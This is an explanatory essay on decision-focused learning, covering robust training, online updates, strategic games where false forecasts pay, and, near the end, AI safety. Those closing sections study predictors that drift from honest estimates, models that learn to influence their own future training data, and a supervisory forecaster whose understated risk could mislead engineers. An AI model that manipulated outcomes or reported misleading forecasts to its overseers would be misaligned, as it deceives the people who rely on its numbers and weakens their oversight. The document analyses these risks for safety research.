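2. Generate a new dataset.
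3. Train the forecaster on the decision loss for that dataset.

They tested this on simulated capacity planning for a service that runs large language models. The forecaster predicts how much text the service will have to process, and the operator uses the forecast to set the service's computing capacity. Too little capacity worsens the service, while too much wastes energy. They trained all the models on 751 sequences of real 2023 traffic from a conversation service. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best possible result.

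| Test data | Ordinary decision-focused | Robust, KL | Robust, Wasserstein | Robust, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Conversations, 2024 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Programming, 2023 | 39.9 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| Programming, 2024 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 27.8 |
| Average, including three mixed datasets | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.5 | 16.4 |

The diffusion method more than halved the average regret. It also cut regret by 60% on the 2023 conversations, where there was almost no shift, so some of the gain probably comes from more varied training data rather than from preparing for the worst case. Simply adding noisy copies of the training data also reduced average regret, to between 27.7% and 29.2%.

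Training on decisions contributed little to the gain. When Wen and colleagues replaced the decision loss with squared error but kept the rest of the method, regret rose by only about 6% on average and fell slightly on three of the seven test sets. Too tight a limit on the generator produces data that hardly differ from the original, while too loose a limit trains the forecaster for shifts that never happen.

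### Updating after every decision

A model can keep learning while in use instead of being trained in advance to handle a shift. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, the model updates after each decision, once the true costs of all the actions are known. The paper proposes two update methods, both of which smooth the optimizer to get useful gradients.

The first method looks for the parameters that minimize the total smoothed loss over all rounds so far, plus random noise. Its guarantee bounds the gap between its average cost and that of the best single model in hindsight. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

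The second method updates its model using only the latest round. Because a single model is a weak standard when conditions keep changing, the guarantee compares the method with the best model for each round. The gap is at most proportional to ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4), where P is the total distance the best parameters move over time. If those parameters settle down, this bound shrinks as T grows, as before. If they move by a similar amount in every round, P grows as fast as T and the bound doesn't shrink.

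Both guarantees require near-ties between actions to be rare, and both include an extra error if the program can't find near-optimal parameters. They also assume that the decision maker learns how every action would have turned out. A driver usually learns only how long the chosen route took, and ARMMAN never learns how a mother it didn't call would have responded.

In the simulation where both methods beat online two-stage training and SPO+, they also had higher forecast errors. The simulation ran for 5,000 rounds, with a linear model choosing one item per round. The true relation was highly nonlinear and changed randomly each round. The best parameters probably moved every round too, so the second guarantee is of little use for this test, and the good result is mostly empirical.

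### A new price or a new constraint

The decision problem can change even if the data don't. Forecast error puts an upper limit on regret for any set of permitted actions, so a small error keeps regret low under new constraints, as long as they don't make the set much larger. Low regret on one problem doesn't guarantee low regret on another.

For example, suppose three items are worth 5, 4 and 1, and a model forecasts 9, 1 and 2. The optimizer picks the best item, so the regret is zero. If that item sells out, the optimizer picks the one worth 1 instead of the one worth 4. Training on the original problem did not penalize the model for ranking the third-best item above the second-best.

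We can test a new price the same way in the two-route driver example. The table shows the average regret of five forecasts as the price of the fixed route changes from its original 3. The first two come from least squares, and the other three have zero regret at the original price.

| Price of fixed route | 2.2 − 2.8x + 2x² | 0.2 + 3.2x | 1.5 + x | −0.7 + 3.2x | −1,497 + 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
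| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 (original) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The accurate quadratic curve works at every price. At the four new prices, the decision-trained line −0.7 + 3.2x does as well as the least-squares line, with an average regret of 0.19. The other two decision-trained lines average 0.75 and 0.88. A decision-trained forecast can therefore work at new prices, but the training loss doesn't ensure it. Even SPO+ doesn't distinguish between the last two lines, but adding some squared error to the loss would favour −0.7 + 3.2x.

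Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues applied the same shifts in terrain costs on the Warcraft maps to two objectives, finding the lowest-cost path and finding a path that is both low-cost and short. The shifts did less harm under the second objective, perhaps because a path's length doesn't depend on the forecasts. They tested each model on the objective it was trained for, so the experiment shows that the harm from a shift depends on the objective, but it doesn't show that a model can switch objectives.

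### Collecting data only where the decision is in doubt

The same geometry can reduce the amount of data that needs to be collected. Liu describes a method that keeps a margin of error around each forecast and compares it with the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change. If the margin is smaller than that distance, more data for those conditions can't change the decision, so the method stops collecting it.

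Suppose the cost of a trip on the variable route has a standard deviation of 2 under each condition. The driver then needs about 16 trips to estimate the average cost to within 1 with 95% confidence. At x = 0, 1 and 2, the average is only 1 away from the fixed route's cost of 3, so the driver needs all 16 trips for each. At x = 3 the gap is 9, and one trip is enough. The total is 49 trips instead of 64. The reduction is modest because the two routes have similar average costs in three of the four conditions, and it would be much larger if most conditions were like x = 3.

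Finding the distance to the nearest change of decision can require a lot of computation when many costs are unknown. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the directions of forecasts. The method starts with a set of candidate models and rescales every forecast to length 1. It then collects data mostly where the rescaled forecasts disagree, and drops the models that do poorly.

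For example, if two models forecast route costs of (2, 1) and (20, 10), their forecasts are far apart but have the same direction, so the disagreement is zero. Forecasts of (2, 3) and (3, 2) are close together but lead to different routes, and their disagreement is 0.39. The measure is only approximate, because (1, 2) and (1, 100) have a disagreement of 0.45 but lead to the same route. Wan and colleagues prove that their method can stop earlier than one based on ordinary distance if there is a clear gap in decision loss between the best models and the rest. In tests on diagnosing heart disease and assigning tasks to language models, their method reached the same decision loss with substantially less data.

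Selective data can also have some of the same effect as a decision loss. If the costs recorded under each condition average to the true cost, ordinary least squares on the driver's 49 trips gives the line 1.4 + 1.4x, which leads to the right route under all four conditions. Equal numbers of trips under each condition would give the original least-squares line, which leads to the wrong route at x = 1. But the new line forecasts a cost of 5.6 at x = 3 instead of 12, because the driver saved trips by learning little about that cost. If the fixed route's price rises to 8, a driver who follows the line will take the 12-cost route at x = 3, and could have learned of this mistake from only one of the 49 trips.

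## Games in which a false forecast can pay

The adversary in Johnson-Yu and colleagues' game represented bad luck, but many decision makers face real opponents, who respond in their own interest. For example, a ranger forecasts where elephants will be and plans patrols, and poachers then decide where to hunt. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train forecasters for such games and proves that the true forecast is not always the most profitable one.

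### The setting

Every player's payoff depends on a hidden state s, such as the number of elephants in each part of a park. One player has to forecast the state from features, while the others can see it. The forecasting player treats the forecast ŝ as true, works out how the resulting game should be played, and takes its own part in that plan, the action a(ŝ). The opponents respond to this action knowing the true state, so the player's payoff is

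U(a(ŝ), r(a(ŝ), s), s)

where r is the opponents' best response. Strategic decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model to maximize the average of this payoff.

Nothing the players do changes the state. This differs from performative prediction, in which, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, a published forecast of a traffic jam can send drivers elsewhere and prevent the jam. The ranger's forecast can change where the poachers go, but not where the elephants are. The poachers also don't tamper with the ranger's data.

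In earlier work on patrols, the unknown was instead how attackers behave. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to predict this, and found that training on the defender's payoff worked better than training for accuracy when data were limited.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts they produce, and production costs nothing. The 12 measures the strength of demand. Firm 2 knows this number, but firm 1 has to forecast it.

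If firm 1 forecasts 12, it looks for the Nash equilibrium, a pair of outputs at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output. A firm's best response to a rival's output of q is (12 − q)/2, so both firms produce 4 in equilibrium. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 forecasts 18. It expects both firms to produce 6, the price to be 6 and each firm to earn 36, so it produces 6. But firm 2 knows that demand is only 12, so it cuts back to (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The price is 3, and firm 1 earns 18. This is half of what it expected, but 2 more than it would have earned with the correct forecast. Firm 2's profit drops from 16 to 9.

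The false forecast works as a commitment. Firm 1 benefits if firm 2 produces less, and firm 2 does so if it knows that firm 1 will produce a lot. A planner could also get this benefit by recognizing that it moves first and accounting for firm 2's response. The table compares the two ways of planning.

| Forecast | Output, Nash planner | Profit | Output, first-mover planner | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
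| 9 | 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 16.9 |
| 12 (true) | 4 | 16 | 6 | 18 |
| 15 | 5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.9 |
| 18 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

With the Nash planner, any forecast between 12 and 24 earns more than an accurate one, while an underestimate earns less. With the first-mover planner, an accurate forecast earns the most.

The gain depends on what firm 2 knows. If firm 2 can't see firm 1's output and expects it to be 4, firm 2 also produces 4, and firm 1 earns only 12. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player sees removes the advantage of moving first. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replies that this is true only if players never randomize. If they can randomize, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the first-mover outcome when the noise is small.

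The gain also depends on firm 2 having the right forecast. If both firms forecast 18, each produces 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. *CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games* (Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2022) describes a milder version, in which owners can gain by hiring a manager who underestimates how easily customers could switch to the rival's product. When firms compete on quantity and both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less than with unbiased managers. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it should hire an unbiased manager.

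Firm 1 could notice its mistake because it planned for a price of 6 and got 3, but some false beliefs fit the prices a firm observes. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies firms that learn the strength of demand from prices, where one firm is wrong about how much each extra unit lowers the price. Suppose firm 1 believes that each unit lowers the price by ½ instead of 1. From the price of 3, it concludes that the strength of demand is 7.5, because 7.5 − ½(6 + 3) = 3. Given these beliefs, 6 is its best response to firm 2's output of 3, so it keeps producing 6 and earning 18. The advantage disappears if rivals can't tell which firms hold the false belief.

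### What the proofs show

Handina and colleagues first prove that a more accurate forecast can lead to a lower payoff. Their example is a patrol game with nine cells, in which the middle cell is worth 3, six cells are worth 1 and two are worth nothing. If poachers attack a cell worth v that the ranger patrols with probability p, the ranger gets v(2p − 1) and the poachers get the negative of that amount.

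If a forecast values every cell at 1, the ranger spreads the patrols evenly, the poachers attack the middle cell, and the ranger loses 2.33. A forecast of 9 for the middle cell and zero for the rest is less accurate by any standard measure, but it leads the ranger to send more than half of the patrols to the middle. The poachers then attack a cell worth 1, and the ranger loses at most 1.

The same can happen without an opponent, as with the bag that has room for one item. In the patrol game, the truth is still the best forecast, and planning on it would limit the ranger's loss to 0.79.

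The proof that a false forecast can lead to a higher payoff than the true one uses a different kind of game, in which the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, as firm 1 did. In the example, the player chooses a number a and the opponent chooses a number b, both between 0 and 1. The player's payoff is b − ½(a − b)², and the opponent wants b to equal a/2 + ¼. If the player forecasts the true state, both choose ½ and the player earns 0.5. If the player instead forecasts a false state in which any a below ¾ would be disastrous, the player chooses ¾, the opponent responds with ⅝, and the player earns 0.62. But a player who knew the true state and allowed for the opponent's response would choose 1 and earn 0.72.

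This proof adapts one from *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024). They show that, under certain smoothness conditions, a player can gain by giving up some of its options if the game has a single Nash equilibrium and other outcomes would be better for the player without hurting the opponent. The false forecast has the same effect as giving up every number below ¾. Handina and Mazumdar also show that giving up options never helps a player who moves first.

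The same reasoning applies to forecasts. A planner that moves first, knows the true state and correctly models the response will choose the action with the highest payoff, so no false forecast can lead it to a better action. Rangers who commit to patrols before the poachers act therefore have no reason to prefer a false forecast to a true one, provided they model the poachers' response correctly.

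Planning for the wrong order of moves may not matter in a patrol problem. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that in a broad class of these games, the best patrol plan to commit to is also part of a Nash equilibrium. In some of them, including the kind used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport, the solution is unique, so planning for either order of moves leads to the same patrols.

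The exception occurs when an attacker is indifferent between several targets. Planners usually assume that the attacker will then choose the target that is best for the defender. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a planner who assumes this expects to lose ⅓. Small changes to the plan can't make the attacker choose that target, and can at best reduce the loss to about ⅔. A quite different plan would keep the loss close to ½. A false forecast that led to this plan could therefore do better than a true one, but only because the planner's assumption about ties was wrong. Such ties are common, because an efficient plan avoids protecting any target more than necessary.

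Handina and colleagues also prove that many plans lie close to a point where the opponent's response changes. In a game with N cells, "close" means within a distance of 1/(2N), which shrinks as the game grows. With 9 cells, at least 48% of randomly chosen plans are this close, and with 123 cells the lower bound is just over 50%. A small forecast error can therefore change the response, although the theorem doesn't show how much this would change the payoff.

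### Elephants and subway riders

To test training on payoffs, Handina and colleagues simulated two patrol games with real data on what the patrols protect. The first used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park, which was divided into nine cells, with a new game for each of 396 days. The second used passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations in 2024, with a new game every eight hours. The simulated attackers always knew the true numbers and the defender's patrol probabilities.

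The study compared two-stage training with three other methods, and all four used the same kind of neural network. The checkpoint method also trained for accuracy but regularly measured the defender's payoff on separate data and kept the best version of the network. The gradient method differentiated through the patrol planner, as in the power-plant case. The hybrid method alternated between accuracy and gradient training, and also kept the best version. The table gives averages over five runs. Payoffs closer to zero are better.

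| Training | Etosha, payoff | Etosha, error | Subway, payoff | Subway, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.6 | 0.41 |
| Checkpoint | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.2 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.8 | 1.10 |
| Hybrid | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.6 | 0.74 |

The hybrid method reduced the average loss by 79% in the park but by only 8% in the subway. In the park, its forecast error was about four times that of two-stage training. If the errors are measured in elephants, its total error across the nine cells was about four elephants a day, compared with one for two-stage training. The gradient method's payoff in the park varied widely between runs.

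In these experiments, apart from ties, a perfect forecast would have done at least as well as any false one, because the planner moved first and modelled the attacker's response. The gains probably come from moving forecast errors to where they do less harm, as on the Warcraft maps. But two-stage training, which aims for accuracy, did best on a simulated map with two separate groups of animals of unequal size, because planning the patrols depended on knowing which group was larger.

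### When the informed opponent moves first

A false forecast can also be a weakness. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) study a smuggler who forecasts the cost of each route and takes the one with the lowest forecast cost. The police know both the true costs and the forecasts, and they add delays to a few road segments before the smuggler sets out. The smuggler sees these delays but must still rely on the forecasts for the original costs.

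For example, suppose two routes cost 2 and 4, and a decision-trained model forecasts 2 and 10. The forecast leads the smuggler to the right route, so its regret is zero. If the police add 3 to the first route's cost, the smuggler should switch to the second. But because the forecast for the second is 10, the smuggler stays on the first, at a cost of 5 instead of 4. The toll in the two-route example exposed the same weakness, but here an opponent chooses the change that does the most harm.

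Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested this on the five-by-five grid, with delays on up to five segments. When the linear model was badly misspecified, SPO+ had about 26% more regret than two-stage training, although it had done better without the delays. Adding random delays to the training cases lowered regret to 6% below that of two-stage training, and adding the most harmful delays lowered it to 14% below. On a larger network based on the roads of Anaheim, California, two-stage training did best in one setting, but all the decision-focused methods had much lower regret in another where costs were harder to predict, even without delays in training.

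### Correcting the planner instead

If a false forecast helps only because the planner ignores the opponent's response, one can correct the planner and use a true forecast instead. Firm 1 can forecast 12, plan as the first mover, produce 6 and earn the same 18. Its accountants would then expect a profit of 18 instead of 36. In the game with two numbers, planning as the first mover with the true forecast earns 0.72, more than the 0.62 earned with the false one. The power-plant network may have had a similar problem, in which overstating demand could make up for the wrong variance in the optimizer.

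This correction requires knowing how the opponent will respond. In principle, a firm could find a profitable overestimate by trial and error, without that knowledge. But the training methods in the patrol experiments calculate the attacker's response from assumed payoffs, so they need much the same knowledge as a corrected planner.

A harder problem is making the commitment credible. Once firm 2 has cut back to 3, a firm 1 that knows demand is 12 would rather produce 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. If firm 2 expects this change of plan, it has no reason to cut back to 3. A firm that believes demand is 18 isn't tempted to produce less, because its best response to 3 would be 7.5. This is the best argument for the false forecast, but there are other ways to commit. Firm 1 could sign contracts to deliver 6 units, or adopt a public rule of producing half of its honest demand forecast. Firm 2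 would have to trust firm 1 to keep to the rule, just as it would have to trust firm 1 to keep acting on a false forecast.

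## Whether decision training turns a predictor into a policy

Firm 1's forecast of 18 was 50% too high as an estimate of demand, and it was useful only because it led the planner to produce 6 units. The concern in AI safety is that people would mistake a policy for a predictor, because decision-focused learning could turn forecasts in general into numbers like this, which lead to good actions but are no longer estimates of what will happen.

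In one sense, every forecasting model that feeds an optimizer is already part of a policy, however it was trained. Hu and colleagues describe two-stage training and decision-focused learning as choosing from the same set of policies, one for each model in the family. Two-stage training picks the model that fits past data best and uses the policy that results, while decision-focused learning picks the model whose policy would have performed best on past data. Sadana and colleagues also treat both methods as ways of learning a policy.

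Training on the decision loss selects forecasts only for the actions they lead to. Hu and colleagues ask why someone with a misspecified model should forecast at all instead of learning a policy directly. They suggest that one benefit of forecasting is that the optimizer keeps every action within the constraints. This is a good practical reason to keep the forecasts, but it doesn't require them to be accurate.

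### Four questions for each case

As before, the honest forecast is the model's best estimate of the quantity on the label. The four questions are (1) whether this forecast has the lowest possible decision loss, (2) whether it is the only one that does, (3) whether training rewards moving away from it, and (4) whether the resulting decisions affect the data for the next round of training. The answers are judgments based on how each case works.

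| Case | Honest forecast still optimal? | The only optimum? | Does training reward departing from it? | Do decisions change later data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | With a flexible model, but often not with a linear one | No | Yes, if the model is too simple | Only if drivers record just the roads they take |
| Power plants | Probably not, because the optimizer assumes a fixed variance | – | Probably | No |
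| Stock for one product | Yes as a quantile, no as a mean | Yes as a quantile | Yes, if the label is "expected demand" | Yes, if the shop doesn't record lost sales |
| Seven-problem benchmark | Often not, because most models are linear | Rarely | Yes, if the model is too simple | No |
| Health calls in India | Probably not with the model used | No | Probably | Yes |
| Medicine in Sierra Leone | Yes, if the demand distributions are right | No | Yes, because the weights depend on outcomes | Yes |
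| Stock portfolios | With a flexible model | Not when limits on the shares bind | Possibly, with few and noisy data | Only if the trades move prices |
| Rain forecast for one user | With a flexible model | No | Yes, if the model is too simple | No |
| Demand that may drift | Not if shortages cost more than leftovers | – | Yes, toward a safety margin | No |
| Ranger who moves first | Yes, apart from ties | No | Yes, if the model makes errors it can shift | No |
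| Firm that plans for a Nash equilibrium | No | – | Yes | No |

Most answers in the last column are "no", partly because researchers usually work with stored or simulated data. The health calls and the medicine allocation are the two cases where a system went into regular use and its decisions affected people's later behaviour. The fourth question is therefore likely to matter more in practice than the table suggests.

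The medicine case also shows that something other than the decision loss can distort forecasts. An accurate forecast of each clinic's demand would lead to a good allocation, but the program trains on a reweighted squared error whose weights favour forecasts that are too high.

### Indifference and pressure

Decision training does not favor the honest forecast over others that tie with it for the lowest possible decision loss. Such ties are usual with linear costs and a flexible model. Training steers the model away from the honest forecast when another forecast has a lower decision loss. This can happen because the model is too simple, because the optimizer needs something other than the labeled quantity, or because an opponent responds to the resulting action.

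When several forecasts tie for the lowest decision loss, one can choose the most accurate without making decisions worse. Adding a small squared-error term to the training loss does roughly this. When the decision loss favors an inaccurate forecast, an accurate one leads to worse decisions unless something else in the system changes.

Both pressure and indifference affect the two-route driver with a straight-line model. The least-squares line, 0.2 + 3.2x, has a squared error of 4.2 and leads to the wrong route at x = 1. The most accurate line that always leads to the right route is just below −0.33 + 3.33x, with a squared error of about 4.33. Pressure therefore changes any forecast by at most about half a unit. The line 1.5 + x has a squared error of 14.25, and almost all of the increase over the least-squares line is due to indifference. In this example, good decisions don't require badly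 wrong forecasts, which occur because the loss doesn't measure accuracy.

Decision training can also pull a forecast away from the average when the uncertain quantity appears in a constraint. Suppose a van can carry 100 kg and a load weighs either 90 or 106 kg with equal probability. The average weight is 98 kg, so an optimizer given that forecast accepts the load, and half the time the van is overweight. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, 2025) proposes one loss that penalizes forecasts leading to impossible plans and another that penalizes forecasts ruling out the best plan, with a single setting to balance them. For the van, the first loss would push the forecast above 100 kg, and the second would push it back down whenever the load turned out to weigh 90 kg. The resulting forecast depends on how cautious the user wants to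 be, so it is no longer an estimate of the average weight.

### The case for concern

People tend to believe the label on a number. Wang and Hasuike recommend reading the inflated return forecasts as scores that lead to decisions, but an investor who sees "predicted return: 40%" has no reason to read it that way unless someone explains what the number means. The advertiser who overpays for a channel and the official who adds a reserve to a forecast that already contains one would be making the same mistake of believing the label.

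This matters more when people use a forecast to supervise an AI system. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a supervisory model that forecasts the consequences of possible actions, and gives the example of an AI agent proposing to install a software patch. Suppose a program allows such a patch if the forecast chance of an outage is below 5%, and the true chance is 4%. A model trained only on this decision could forecast 4% or 0.01%, because the program would allow the patch either way. But an engineer who reads 0.01% may decide not to make a backup.

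A company that monitors only its costs will not notice bad forecasts as long as they lead to good decisions. It may discover them only when a price or constraint changes, as with the toll on the fixed route. By then, other departments may have used the same forecasts for their own plans.

The most serious concern is that a model could learn to influence the world. If a company retrains its model on the results of decisions based on the model's forecasts, forecasts that change people's behaviour in ways that improve those results could score better than forecasts that only describe it.

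### The reply

Training on a fixed set of past data doesn't reward a forecaster for influencing outcomes. In the decision loss, c is a recorded cost, so changing the forecast changes the action that the program evaluates but doesn't change c. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam might clear the road in real life, but it wouldn't change the traffic recorded in last year's data.

The objective is also explicit. Anyone can look up the power-plant operator's penalties for shortage and excess, and argue that they should be different. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about goals that designers never specified, such as a drive for self-preservation that an AI system picks up from human text. A forecasting model that chooses the cheapest path across a grid seems unlikely to develop such a drive.

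Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal bad forecasts even when the results are good. This is easy when the outcomes are on record, and the researchers did it after the trial in India. It is harder in the patch example, because telling 4% from 0.01% requires a record of many similar patches.

The reply is convincing for a one-step problem with stored data, where the main danger is that people misread the forecasts. It is less convincing for the health calls, where the objective covers many weeks and deliberately rewards changing what mothers do. That influence is the purpose of the program and works through phone calls that everyone knows about. But the example shows that decision-focused learning can also use objectives that depend on how people respond.

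### Paying forecasters by results

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with human experts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. The firm follows the recommendation, observes what happens, and pays the expert by a formula fixed in advance. They ask which formulas give the expert an incentive to be honest in both the recommendation and the prediction.

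Paying an expert for accuracy doesn't ensure that it recommends the best action. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has only one possible outcome. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy (defined here so that higher is better), an honest prediction earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert will therefore recommend the bad action, because its outcome is easier to predict.

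Paying the expert a fixed share of the firm's result leads the expert to recommend honestly, but gives them no reason to predict anything accurately. The decision loss is similar, since it scores a model only on the cost of the resulting action.

To also get an honest estimate of the project's expected value, the firm can offer the expert shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays the value of the project, and q shares cost q²/2 in total. If the best action has an expected value of 6, the expert's expected profit is 6q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 6, so the number of shares the expert buys equals the expected value. Recommending an action with an expected value of 4 would earn the expert at most 8, compared with 18 for the best action, so the expert still has an incentive to recommend the best action.

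Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is about as much as a firm can get. A formula that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about anything else concerning its outcome. It can't reward the expert for revealing whether an expected value of 6 means a certain 6 or an even chance of 0 and 12. (The firm can still pay for honest predictions of events that don't depend on its decision.)

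Training on past data can often avoid this limit. If the records show how long every route took each day, a program can score the forecasts for all of them, and steering the driver to a predictable route doesn't improve the score. The limit applies when only the chosen action has a recorded outcome. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that predictions about the other actions then become counterfactual, so nobody can check them, and experts may gain by misreporting. A forecaster trained for accuracy would face the same problem if it learned only from the routes it recommends.

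One solution is to randomize. Suppose the driver takes the less promising route on 5% of days, and the program multiplies the score for that route's forecast by 20. On average, the forecast then counts as much as if the driver took the route every day. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that rewarding honest forecasts for all actions requires giving every action some chance of being chosen. Randomizing is acceptable for commuting but much less so if an action is dangerous.

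Another solution, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. An easily predictable action would help them all equally, so none gains by steering the decision toward it. The paper proves that under such a rule, a decision maker who judges each action by its most favourable prediction chooses the best action in any equilibrium.

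### When decisions change the training data

A model's decisions can distort the data it is later trained on, even if nothing rewards it for influencing that data. Suppose the driver retrains the straight line by least squares, using only the latest trips on the variable route. Under the original line, the driver takes that route only at x = 0, where the cost is 2. If the retrained line is flat at 2, the driver takes the route under all conditions, including x = 3, where the cost is 12. The average regret rises from 0.25 to 2.5. Retraining on the new trips then restores the original line, and the cycle repeats.

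A medical example shows how this could hurt people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, whose risk was lower because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of this prediction would take away the care that had kept their risk low. ARMMAN's model avoids this mistake by forecasting each mother's listening separately with and without a call. But if health workers always call the same kinds of mothers, later records will contain few examples of how those mothers behave without a call.

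Krueger and colleagues studied when training also rewards a model for changing its own data. In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest forecast is zero for each. However, if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always forecasting just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error in each round but removes the first number's error of 1 from the next, which lowers the average total to about 1.25.

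Models almost never learned this trick under ordinary training, because each step reduces only the current error. That changed with the addition of an outer loop that trained many models in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that happened to make their own future easier to predict survived, and large groups often ended up with distorted forecasts. Both setups used the same measure of success, so the selection procedure alone made the difference.

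This can also happen without an outer loop. In a second test, each model played a game against its own previous choice. Defecting always gave a better immediate reward, but cooperating every time gave a better reward over time. A learner designed to ignore the future should therefore defect. Yet in three out of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method, and without an outer loop, the learner settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its choices, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefits of having cooperated before.

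The researchers also simulated a news recommender trained to predict which article each user would click. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. Rotating the models among several copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, mostly solved the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work for the recommender.

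The recommender's training and selection both used accuracy, so avoiding decision-focused learning doesn't remove the incentive to influence the world. The incentive comes from feedback. A decision loss does change what the influence would be for. Suppose patients in Sierra Leone stop visiting a clinic after it has turned them away several times. A system that neglected this clinic would soon face less demand there, and so less unmet demand. Training on past records would give no credit for this, but a government that tried several versions and kept the one with the least unmet demand might select it. (The researchers in Sierra Leone measured consumption, which would fall in this example and so reveal the problem.)

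A direct experiment would be to train the same model for accuracy and for decisions, retrain each version on the results of its own decisions, and track how far the forecasts drift from the truth. Wang and Hasuike come closest to the first half by comparing forecasts from both kinds of training with actual returns, but their simulated trades don't affect those returns. Krueger and colleagues tested feedback, but with toy learners instead of decision-focused models. Their results show that the effect is possible, but give little indication of its likely size in a real inventory or health system.

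### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some AI safety researchers want to avoid training on consequences altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities and explain observations without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research or check the actions of other AI systems. Two parts of the proposal are directly relevant to decision-focused learning.

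First, training should use a fixed objective and a static dataset, with no feedback from the real world. Ordinary decision-focused learning on past data meets this requirement. Second, each question should have only one answer that minimizes the training loss. The paper argues that if several answers are equally good, a hidden process inside the model could choose among them to influence events. Decision-focused learning usually fails this requirement because many forecasts tie on the decision loss. When the forecaster is a straight line, the choice among tied forecasts depends on harmless details such as where training started. The worry is more serious for a large model that understands how people will use its answers.

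The paper also distinguishes between learning from observations and having a preference. A classifier trained in the standard way has no goal, but one that puts twice as much weight on one class as on another has a preference. For example, if it rains on a third of days and rainy days get double weight, the forecast rises from 1/3 to 1/2. By this standard, the forecasting model in Sierra Leone has a preference for avoiding shortages. The newsvendor's loss also penalizes one kind of error more than the other, but the resulting forecast is honest if it is labeled as a 75% quantile. The test therefore detects that someone's preferences have shaped a number, which doesn't always make the number dishonest.

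In their later paper, Bengio and colleagues call the first requirement "consequence-invariant" training. Training must not reward or select a predictor because of the consequences of using its predictions. The predictor can still forecast consequences, and later outcomes may be added to the data for a future training run as ordinary observations. But developers must not use real-world results to choose among versions of the model. Decision-focused learning does not meet their definition of honesty even with fixed data, because the quality of the resulting action determines which forecasts training favours.

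Their safety argument depends on this requirement. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper's reason for expecting C to be small is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. A decision loss removes that reason, although training on stock-ordering costs needn't favour predictors that are dangerous in other ways. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. The paper also specifies what some parts of the system must do without giving finished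 algorithms for them.

The rule against selecting on real results would also be hard for most organizations to follow. ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused system after a field trial, and few companies would ignore which of two systems saved more money. Choosing once between two models creates much less selection pressure than automatically replacing models thousands of times, so a more practical rule might limit how often and how automatically an organization selects models on real results.

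### Separating the forecast from the decision

Bengio and colleagues would put all choices of action in a separate outer layer, with explicit criteria that people can audit. The same separation works for ordinary optimization. One model is trained to forecast accurately, and training on decisions changes only the rule that turns its forecasts into actions.

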